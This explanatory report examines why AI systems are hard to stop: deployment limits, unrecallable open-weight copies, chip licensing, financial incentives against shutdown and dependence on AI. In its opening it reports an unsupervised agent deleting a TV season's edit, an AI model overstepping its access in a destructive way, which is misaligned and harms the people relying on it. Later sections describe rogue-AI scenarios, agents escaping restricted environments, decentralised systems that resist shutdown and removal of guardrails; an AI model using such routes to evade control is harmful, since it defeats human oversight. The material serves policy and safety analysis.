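Other losses may be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. If the original footage survives, editors can recut the season, but that means repeating months of work.

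### Responses between a patch and a shutdown

The idea of a graded set of responses goes back to the 2023 toolkit by O'Brien and colleagues, who in turn drew on a paper by Shevlane and coauthors and on the way computer-security teams handle break-ins. The toolkit has five categories, which a developer can combine:

| What the developer limits | An example from the toolkit |
|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Shut out everyone except users on an approved list |
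| How much they use it | Cap the number of products that customers may build on it |
| What it can do | Reset each conversation after a set number of answers |
| What it is for | Ban high-stakes uses, or offer a narrower version for one job |
| Whether it runs at all | Withdraw it, and forbid its return until independent reviewers agree |

One of their invented cases shows why such combinations help. A company raises the number of requests users may make per hour. Users then build agents that were impractical before, and some of these help destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other restrictions. The company doesn't have to change the model, because the fault came from a setting.

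*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up from the same institute, adds that these measures depend on continuous monitoring and on thresholds for when staff should use them. Many developers have adopted at least part of this in their written policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed limits on access and conditions for halting a deployment among the common elements.

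Companies also used several of the tools in 2026, though not necessarily from the toolkit. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations and sends blocked requests to an older model. OpenAI made a pause the default when staff can't dismiss a serious alert in time.

The rules for turning a system back on are less developed. O'Brien and colleagues call for extensive testing, preferably with outsiders involved, and an extremely high bar for restoring any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They also want service contracts to allow for emergencies, because a promise of constant availability could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon. But *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a search for published criteria for resuming that found almost no numerical criteria except for protecting model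 weights. The search used an AI model and may have missed some.

The closest proposal in the post, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a stricter standard for resuming than for pausing. For example, a company might pause when its monitor misses more than 5% of planted attacks and resume only when it misses less than 2%. The gap would keep the company from switching a model on and off whenever the miss rate fluctuated around 5%. The proposal doesn't define what counts as adequate for each dangerous ability, so a company adopting it would still have to choose its own numbers.

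## Copies that nobody can recall

Capping requests, withdrawing a model and deciding when to bring it back all require control of the servers that run it. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, because each download is a complete copy that runs without any connection to the developer.

The developer can later delete the original files, and other websites may agree to delete their copies. That makes the model harder for new users to find, but anyone who has already downloaded it still has a copy and can upload it again. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a hosted model.

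### What people can still limit after publication

A developer can correct an open-weight model by publishing a repaired version, but each user decides whether to install it. A shop whose chatbot insults customers will probably install it, while someone who uses the old version to write malicious software has no reason to.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes, and sometimes those guardrails are weak to begin with. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, and its safeguards did not intervene. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 for every user at once,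 but Moonshot can add one to Kimi K3 only on its own servers.

Cloud companies can close the accounts of customers who run a banned model, but they first have to know about it. Customers who rent whole machines and encrypt the files can make the model hard to detect.

The hardware that a large model needs is a more dependable limit. The memory for the weights, in bytes, is

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

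where $N$ is the number of weights and $b$ the number of bits used to store each one. Suppose an open-weight model has a trillion weights:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Data-centre chips with 80 GB each | Gaming cards with 24 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 84 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 42 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 21 |

At 4 bits, the model and the memory it needs for the conversations it is handling would fit on one server with eight data-centre chips. Most households couldn't afford such a server, but a university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could. Owners of weaker machines can keep part of the model in slower memory and wait longer for answers.

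Hardware limits how much work a copy can do more than whether it can run at all. One server may be able to handle a hundred users at a time, but not a million. Smaller models need far less hardware, and some run on a single gaming graphics card.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

An unrecallable copy is more worrying if it is nearly as capable as the best hosted models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of ability. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in score is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

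The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well at hacking as hosted models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* from October 2026, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests and their ranges overlap, so these figures don't show whether the gap has kept shrinking.

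Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concludes that public tests understate how far open-weight models lag by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four. The post also says private tests could exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies, which may serve a degraded version.

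The lag limits how long a government can keep an ability out of circulation by withdrawing a hosted model. Even if the US government had kept Fable 5 offline for good, a lag of four to seven months from its release in June 2026 means that open-weight models of similar ability would have been released between October 2026 and January 2027, and nobody could have withdrawn them. The delay is still useful if software companies spend it repairing flaws, but AISI warns that a shorter lag gives them less time, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

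### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose a government bans an open-weight model after 1,000 people have downloaded it. Investigators find and remove each copy with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that they remove every copy is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies survive.

| Copies | Each removed with probability 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
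|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

To have an even chance of removing all 1,000, the investigators could miss no more than about one copy in 1,400.

Real copies are not independent or equally easy to find, so the success of a recall depends on the few people most determined to keep the model. If 990 of the copies belong to companies that obey the ban, those may all be gone within a week. Suppose people hide the other ten, and investigators have a one-half chance of finding each. The average chance of removal across all 1,000 copies is then 99.5%, but the chance of removing all of them is only $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000.

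Investigators also wouldn't know when they had found every copy, because a website can count only its own downloads, not the copies that people passed on afterwards. If they missed even one, its owner could upload it and many other people could download it within hours.

How much the remaining copies matter depends on how they cause harm. If 1,000 copies each send 10,000 fraudulent messages a day, removing 990 cuts the daily total from 10 million to 100,000, so an incomplete recall still prevents 99% of the harm. Similarly, if an open-weight model flatters its users and nearly everyone moves to a repaired version, a few old copies on forgotten disks do little damage.

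One surviving copy matters much more when a single use can cause the harm. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only a working copy, an adequate computer and perhaps an afternoon. Cutting the number of copies from 1,000 to ten helps only if it takes the model away from the people who would misuse it, and they are the most likely to have hidden their copies. Even then, a recall achieves little if another open-weight model can do the same thing.

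### Systems without a central off switch

Some people build systems so that no single operator can stop them. The usual example is an agent that uses a blockchain. The computers that maintain a blockchain can also run small programs stored on it, in return for fees. If one computer drops out, the others keep running the programs, so a court order against one operator has almost no effect on them.

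A large AI model can't practically run that way. Many computers on the network repeat each calculation to check it, and with a trillion-weight model, each would need hundreds of gigabytes of memory and a server's worth of chips. An agent of this kind would therefore keep its money and its rules on the blockchain and get its decisions from a model that runs somewhere else. This leaves several places to cut:

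| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | How someone could cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The developer of a hosted model, or anyone who runs an open-weight one | Block the account, though the agent's software may switch to another model |
| Servers | Cloud companies, or individuals who rent out machines | Close the account or switch off the machine |
| Money | Investors, users who pay fees, or the agent's own earnings | Freeze funds at an exchange, or stop people paying |
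| Access to websites and services | The companies that run them | Cancel its credentials or require proof of identity |
| The blockchain record | Thousands of independent operators, who earn fees | Very difficult |

Someone has to pay for the server an agent runs on. Suppose the agent rents an eight-chip server for $20 an hour and has $20,000. It can run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, before the server's owner has no reason to keep it running. If it earns more than $480 a day, it can run indefinitely. Cutting off its income can therefore stop it even when nobody can find the server, but too slowly for an emergency.

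*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests several measures of this kind: identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work sites, and campaigns to persuade people not to cooperate with a dangerous system. Researchers have tested in laboratories whether AI systems can copy themselves, but a system can spread without that ability because people who profit from it can copy it.

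Spreading a system over many operators doesn't always make it harder to stop. Suppose ten operators take part, and the authorities have a 50% chance of shutting down each one, independently of the others.

- If each operator runs a full copy, the authorities must shut down all ten. They succeed about 0.1% of the time.
- If each operator runs a different tenth of the model, shutting down any one of them stops the system. They succeed 99.9% of the time.
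- If three operators run each tenth, making thirty in all, the authorities must shut down all three holders of at least one part. They succeed about 74% of the time.

An investigator needs to know which parts of a system have spares. A network with thirty operators may still depend on a single company for payments or for the model.

### Three last resorts

In November 2025, RAND published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study of what the United States could do if a dangerous AI system had already spread around the world. Vermeer assumes an extreme case in which the system is an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the survival of the government. He examines three options that could conceivably have global reach and that one country might carry out quickly by itself. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to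 a data centre, which he considers preferable wherever responders can identify specific targets.

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an **electromagnetic pulse**, a very short, strong electric field over a wide area. The field drives a surge of voltage through wires and circuits. It peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a piece of metal one centimetre long picks up about 500 volts, enough to destroy some small components.

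The effect on a data centre is much less certain. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, and the same piece of metal inside would pick up only 50 volts. Long wires collect far more energy than short ones, so the pulse might harm the electricity grid more than the computers. Vermeer thinks nobody can know the real effect without setting off such a pulse.

The option would also take an enormous number of weapons. Each explosion would produce a field above three-quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

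$$\frac{0.1 \times 150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150$$

explosions. They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might respond with their own weapons. People would also lose electricity, telephones and computers that they might need to fight whatever remained of the system.

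**A global internet shutdown.** This would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

| Target | How the shutdown would work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, by which networks tell each other which addresses they can reach | The largest network companies withdraw their routes all at once | Many of these companies are outside the United States, and automated systems might restore the routes |
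| The domain name system, which turns names of websites into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers switch them off | Other computers keep copies of the records, and software can use numerical addresses directly |
| Physical connections | Crews disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables | There are over 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of cables, besides private links and satellites |

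The domain name system looks like the easiest target, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If they all shut those servers down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But people need website names much more than software does, so this shutdown might hinder the public more than the AI system.

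Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and certain groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic, though it would not cut off every route. Hospitals, banks, traffic control and armed forces would lose services they depend on. None of the three methods would remove any copies, so responders would still have to find them and organise the search without the internet.

One kind of specialised AI, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the dangerous system. The other kind, hunter/killer AI, would find and delete that system's copies. Both would have to break into computers around the world. The hunter could have whole data centres reserved for it, while its target might have only the machines it had broken into.

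Both tools might fail against a capable opponent, and they could create a second problem like the first, because a program designed to spread everywhere and survive removal is hard to recall. Its designers could build in an off switch, but the opposing system might find and use it. Tight controls on the hunter might also make it too weak to win. Ordinary users would have intrusive software on their machines, and digital vermin would slow those machines down.

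Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools probably offer no reliable answer to a system that has spread worldwide. The study is a preliminary analysis of published material and doesn't estimate how likely such a crisis is. Its case against the electromagnetic pulse is still convincing, because most of the damage to the public would occur whether or not the pulse stopped the AI.

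Barnett and colleagues similarly consider it fairly straightforward, technically, to shut down a system that runs only in data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. Both studies recommend preparing before a crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by AI agents, which they ran four times with people playing senior US security officials. The players also recommended preparing in advance.

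### Controls on chips

Authorities who can't find every copy of a model might still control the chips that large models need. They could track where the chips are, or require chips to stop working unless their permission to run is regularly renewed.

A chip could help to prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds to return at the speed of light in fibre, 200,000 kilometres per second, the chip is at most

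$$\frac{200{,}000 \times 0.010}{2} = 1{,}000$$

kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. They might show that a chip sold to a firm in Texas is no longer in North America, though not which building it is in or what it is running.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, proposed chips that need an operating licence to work, as Axios reports. The regular message that Nitzberg described to Hall is a version with a very short licence. Such a scheme could work like this:

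1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, where the owner can't read or change it.
2. The chip sends the licensing authority a fresh random number.
3. The authority checks the chip's status and returns a signed permission containing that number and an expiry time.
4. The chip checks the signature and runs until the permission expires.
5. If no new permission arrives, the chip stops.

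The random number prevents an owner from saving an old permission and using it again. As with the permissions in OpenAI's Control Room, shorter licences allow faster stops but create more traffic. A million chips would send the authority nearly 17,000 requests a second with a one-minute licence, but only about 12 a second with a one-day licence. Chips also stop if they can't renew their licences, so a long failure at the authority would stop every chip.

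The main advantage over a search is that responders don't have to find the chip. A hidden server that fails to renew its licence stops wherever it is. Responders still have to know which chips to refuse renewal, or else refuse a whole group and stop innocent users too.

Simple versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS says they need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Barnett and colleagues are more pessimistic. They rate a measure "high" if it faces no technological hurdles, "medium" if it needs significant work, and "low" if it lacks even a working prototype and important parts of it remain undefined:

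| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres regularly | High |
| Monitoring or restricting use at the data centre | High |
| Gathering AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Chips that securely report their own location | Low |
| Controls on use built into the chip | Low |
| Checking that new chips contain the required controls | Low |
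| Monitoring or restricting consumer hardware | Low |

The ratings are preliminary judgements and cover only technology. A country with the legal power could start inspections soon, but a licensed chip needs a finished design, testing against determined attackers, and a factory to make it. CNAS adds that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all the chips carried the controls.

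Chips already sold would still lack those controls. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that computing power for AI will grow tenfold in two years. If that is right, every new chip needs a licence from today, and no chips wear out, then unlicensed chips will supply only a tenth of the total in two years. But that tenth will equal all the computing power the world has for AI now, and it will still run today's models.

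Delay makes this much worse. At the same rate of growth, unlicensed computing power more than triples for each year the new design takes, so a two-year delay would leave ten times as much permanently outside the scheme. The lead time therefore matters even if no emergency occurs during it.

For older chips, authorities would have to rely on sales records, inspections and control of the power supply to the buildings that house them. These methods can cover large data centres well, but small groups of chips are harder to track. If authorities could account for 99.9% of a million older chips, the missing 1,000 could fill 125 eight-chip servers, each able to run its own copy of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. Tracking that thorough could prevent someone from secretly running a service for millions of people, but it could not guarantee that every copy had stopped.

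Developers could also tie the weights to particular hardware before release, so that a copy would not run easily on other machines. Barnett and colleagues rate this method "low" too. They give a "high" rating to limiting open release and to allowing access to a model only through its developer's servers, but both require a decision before anyone publishes the weights.

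## Financial limits: who loses money when a system stops

A developer that can reach every copy of a model may still refuse to stop it because of the cost. The company that stops a system loses revenue immediately, while most of the benefit goes to other people, who avoid a harm that might never have happened.

### A stop that pays for society but not for the operator

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a month from an AI system. Its engineers find a 1% chance that the system will cause $200 billion of harm in the coming month, and they need to shut it down for a month to remove the danger. The expected harm is $2 billion, so society gains about $1 billion if the company stops the system.

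The company would bear only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, so it can expect to lose $0.1 billion by keeping the system running and $1 billion by stopping it. If it considers only its own losses, it will keep the system running.

On these numbers, stopping the system is worthwhile for society once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%, but for the company only once it exceeds 10%. Between those two figures, the company has a financial reason to leave a dangerous system running.

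Lost revenue is only a rough measure of what society loses. Customers usually value a service at more than they pay for it, which makes the true loss larger. But money they spend with a rival instead is not a loss to society. The company still loses that revenue, and if 5% of its customers leave for good, it loses a further $0.6 billion a year.

Vermeer, who doubts that companies have an incentive to use a kill switch, told Hall that a shutdown hurts a company's competitive position as well as its operations. Competition has already affected policy at Anthropic, which once promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its control over them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, citing what could happen if one developer paused and others did not, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

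### How liability and insurance change the result

Making the company pay for more of the harm can change its decision, depending on the details. The table uses the same invented case and changes only who pays.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from carrying on | Loss from stopping | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company bears 5% of the harm | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | Carry on |
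| It is liable for all the harm and can pay | $2 billion | $1 billion | Stop |
| It is liable for all the harm but has only $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | Carry on |
| An insurer covers all the harm for a premium already paid | $0 | $1 billion | Carry on |
| An insurer charges $2 billion for each month at this risk | $2 billion | $1 billion | Stop |
| A fund repays 95% of the revenue lost in a stop | $0.1 billion | $0.05 billion | Stop |

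Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't lose more than it has. In this example, the company needs at least $100 billion in assets before full liability makes stopping the system cheaper than running it. The effect of liability also depends on how likely the company thinks a disaster is. If its managers put the chance at 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected cost is only $0.2 billion even under full liability, and they keep the system running.

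Ordinary insurance can weaken a company's incentive to prevent a disaster, because a fully insured company loses nothing beyond the premium it has already paid. The insurer has to be able to raise the premium when the risk rises, so someone has to estimate the risk and report it to the insurer. There is no long record of AI disasters on which to base that premium.

The fund in the last row is less familiar, but it corrects the company's incentive. The company now bears 5% of the harm and 5% of the cost of stopping, so it prefers to stop whenever the risk exceeds 0.5%, which is also the threshold for society as a whole. A government could reasonably pay for this, since it would spend $0.95 billion to spare other people an expected $1.9 billion of harm. However, companies might claim for stops they wanted to make anyway, such as withdrawing a product that was losing money, so the fund would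 have to check that the danger was real.

### Adopting a technology before its harms are known

The company in that example knew the risk and could stop. With a new technology, firms often have to decide before anyone knows how harmful it is, and some find later that they can't go back. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model of this problem. It makes the following assumptions:

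- Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one, and the new one improves faster.
- The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, this comes to light at an unpredictable moment, which they call a disaster.
- After a disaster, each sector that uses the new technology does damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. The damage outweighs the benefit, so every sector that can switch back does.
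- Each sector that has adopted the technology has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back.
- The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is. This learning happens at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology.

Once students use chatbots routinely, for example, schools may be unable to undo the change even if it proves bad for learning.

A planner who cares about the whole economy should let a sector adopt the new technology when the gain from using it now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. With the new technology equally suited to every sector, the condition is

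$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

$Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are their growth rates. The left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, $\mu$ is the current probability that the technology is the harmful kind, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and $\eta$ is the chance of getting stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses from then on: the old output it could have returned to, and the amount by which the damage, $\delta$ times $Q_N$, exceeds the new output. Dividing by the discount rate $\rho$ minus the growth rate adds up the losses over all future years, with later years counting for less.

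Gradual adoption is best because waiting provides information. If every sector switched at once and a disaster followed, many would be unable to switch back. If the sectors that would do the least damage switch first, the more dangerous ones switch only after years without bad news.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman give the technology a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors that use the technology get stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. These values and their formula give the following path, as long as no disaster occurs:

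| Years | Chance that the technology is harmful | Sectors that should have adopted it, if it grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one, even though the faster one is more useful and starts being adopted slightly earlier. Its adoption takes longer because its potential damage also grows faster. In a sector where the damage is three times output, being stuck with the technology means a net loss of twice the output every year. Added up over the future, the loss is $2/(0.04-0.026)$, or about 143 years' output, with the slower technology and $2/(0.04-0.038)$, or 1,000 years' output, with the faster one. The loss from a short delay is small compared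 with the benefits still to come.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the sector stays stuck for ever. If it could escape after ten years, the two figures would be about 19 and 20 years' output, and the reason for greater caution with the faster technology would almost disappear. With AI, firms may well be able to rebuild most of what they have dismantled within ten years, so the general case for gradual adoption looks stronger than the case for slowing down because growth is fast.

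In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too quickly because each counts only the damage it would bear itself. A tax equal to the expected damage that others would bear can correct this. In the earlier example, the tax would be $1.9 billion for the month. Like liability, it makes the firm count the whole harm, but the firm pays before anything goes wrong, so the tax still works if the firm later goes bankrupt.

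The right tax differs from sector to sector, and a government may not know enough to set each one. A single rate fails when the most harmful uses are also the ones that cost firms least. Social media companies, for instance, might profit from AI-made disinformation that damages democracy. For such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until more time has passed without a disaster.

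Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that firms will abandon the technology after a disaster if they can. The company in the opening example would not, because its share of the harm is too small. They acknowledge in a footnote that without this assumption firms would behave even worse, since some would keep using the technology even when they could switch back.

They list other gaps in the model. It leaves out the possibility that early use in a few sectors might teach society about the risks or might increase them. It values a gamble at its average result, although most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. It also includes no way to prevent misuse, although having one could justify faster adoption. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts.

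The chance of getting stuck is also fixed. Because the condition multiplies $\mu$ by $\eta$, halving this chance justifies as much extra adoption as halving the chance that the technology is harmful. A firm that pays to keep its old system working could therefore adopt AI sooner without increasing the expected loss.

### The money that depends on AI

Investors have not followed this gradual path. Thomä and Caldecott cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that companies will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028. They also estimate from share prices that investors expect technology companies to provide more than two-thirds of the growth in stock-market earnings over the next five years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 calls the pace of AI investment unprecedented and warns that some global share indices have become more concentrated in a narrow group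 of AI-related companies.

Much of the new money is borrowed. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, now account for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In *‘Not everybody always wins’*, Dina (2026) puts total AI debt for the year at about $450 billion by the start of October.

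Some companies in the industry also finance one another. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

These figures differ in reliability. The $2.9 trillion is a forecast, the two-thirds is inferred from share prices, and the $1.4 trillion consists of promises, so none of them is audited income. Stopping a system could make the promises worthless. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which agrees to buy $15 billion of chips. If the developer has to withdraw its main model and can't pay, the chip maker loses the sales and much of the value of its stake at the same time.

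Commitments like these also determine how long a developer can afford to stop. A developer with $3 billion in cash that must pay $0.7 billion a month for chips, buildings and interest, whether or not its models run, can survive a little over four months without revenue. Doubling its commitments would reduce that to about two months. The developer might be unwilling to stop even while it still has cash, and once the cash runs out it would need help to continue the stop.

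### Stranded compute

A long or widespread stop would leave data centres underused. In their work on Silicon Boundaries, Thomä and Caldecott call computing capacity "stranded" if companies have built or planned it but society later decides not to use it.

Thomä and Caldecott take the idea from climate finance. In the calculation they reproduce, the world could emit 886 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 and still limit warming to 2 degrees. By 2011, 565 billion tonnes of that budget remained, and known reserves of coal, oil and gas would emit several times that amount if burned. If governments enforced the limit, companies could never sell most of those reserves, and investors who had paid for them would lose money. They think technology shares may contain a similar "Silicon Bubble". By their estimate, the technology sector is worth two to three times as much as fossil-fuel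 companies were when analysts first made the argument about carbon.

The harm from computing depends on how people use it as well as on the amount, so nobody can calculate a computing budget the way climate scientists can calculate a carbon budget. For example, a government might restrict personal uses of AI and still want more capacity for hospitals.

Owners can also repurpose chips more easily than coal. A ban on one model strands very little, because its chips can run another. A ban on all models above a certain ability would strand more, although owners could still use the chips to run weaker models, probably earning less.

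In another respect, computing is a worse investment to interrupt than coal, because chips become outdated whereas unmined coal keeps its energy. If $10 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, a month of idleness wastes about $167 million.

Money already spent is no reason to keep a harmful system running. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion to build, would bring in another $3 billion over its remaining life and would cause $4 billion of harm. Closing it leaves society $1 billion better off, since the $10 billion has been spent either way. But the owners and lenders were counting on the $3 billion, so they have good reason to fight the closure. Deciding not to build the data centre would have saved the $10 billion as well, and fewer people would have had reason to oppose that decision.

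Keeping a system running doesn't necessarily protect investors either. In one of Thomä and Caldecott's scenarios, companies deploy AI without limits, and the resulting social damage destroys the profits investors hoped for. In November, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, named weaker public trust as one thing that could turn AI investment into a threat to financial stability, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A disaster that a company could have prevented by stopping its system might weaken trust more than the stop would have.

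### What a sharp fall could do

Official warnings have become stronger as debt has grown. According to Realtid's *IMF*, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said in October 2025 that companies were financing the boom mainly with equity, so a fall need not spread to the financial system. In April 2026, the IMF still judged that the effect of an AI slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October 2026, it warned that a correction could have global consequences.

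Borrowing is the main reason a fall in AI share prices might spread. Investors who bought AI shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices drop, which pushes prices down further. Realtid gives the IMF's example of the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which lost money on large, concentrated AI positions in July 2026 and had to sell when its lenders demanded more collateral.

The IMF tested how banks would cope with a hypothetical downturn set off by an AI slowdown and trouble in bond markets. MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that most banks came through it. But Vamvakidis and Wu note that banks with 22% of global banking assets would have less capital than regulators require, compared with 18% a year earlier. They add that governments now have much less room to support their economies after a shock.

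A mild version of the fall has since happened. Major share indices dropped by around 4–6% over the three months to late November because of doubts about AI and technology companies, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The effects on other markets were limited, which is mildly encouraging, but a drop of this size is weak evidence about the effects of a much larger one. The Bank of England's November report still described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought stress increasingly likely to spread.

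These institutions were studying what happens if AI earns less than investors expect, and a shutdown would work differently. If one company stopped one model, much of its business would probably move to rivals, and the market might hardly react. If a government stopped every model of a certain kind overnight, no rival could take over the work, and investors would have no time to adjust. In that second case, pension savers and bank customers could lose money even though they never chose to run an AI system.

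### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026 despite these incentives. On August 7, OpenAI said it would slow the development and release of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios thought this might be the first such commitment by a leading developer.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on August 28 and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1, when it announced that Astra would be available soon.

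The September incident, in which a research model reached the internet through a configuration error, led to another pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training its most capable models on October 1. It disclosed this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

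These pauses were not free. OpenAI had to pay for the stricter security, and every week of delay gives rivals time to catch up. But none of the paused training was earning money yet. The contrast with earlier withdrawals helps to show what the company avoided:

| What stopped | Were customers already using it? | What they could use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training runs, August and September 2026 | No | OpenAI's existing models |
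| The faulty GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, for a few days | The previous version |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes, for three days | Anthropic's other models |

In each case the developer could keep selling something very similar. Suppose a new model would add $200 million a month to a company's revenue. Launching it two weeks late costs about $100 million, and perhaps less if customers buy it later. If a service already earns $1 billion a month, switching it off for two weeks costs about $500 million, and some customers won't come back.

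The pauses therefore show that a large developer can afford to delay unreleased work for a few weeks when it is worried enough, and they are evidence against the view that competition makes any voluntary pause impossible. But they are very weak evidence of how close the financial limit is for a system that thousands of businesses pay for, because no developer had to give up such a system. A better test would be a company that withdrew its main source of revenue without a government order, had no similar model to offer instead, and kept the system off until the fault was fixed.

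## Social limits: dependence and the loss of alternatives

A developer may be willing to give up the revenue from its main model while its customers still depend on the model. How badly a shutdown hurts customers depends largely on what they have kept from before they adopted AI, such as staff who know the job and older software that still runs.

### How a fallback disappears

Imagine an airline with 40 schedulers, who reassign pilots and cabin crew when bad weather disrupts flights.

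1. The airline buys an AI system that proposes new crew schedules. The schedulers check each proposal and still build some schedules by hand.
2. The proposals are usually good, so the schedulers start approving them quickly and work by hand only on odd cases. New recruits never learn to build a schedule from nothing.
3. Managers notice that four people can do the remaining work. The other 36 leave or move to other jobs.
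4. The airline cancels its old scheduling software, because nobody uses it and the licence is expensive.
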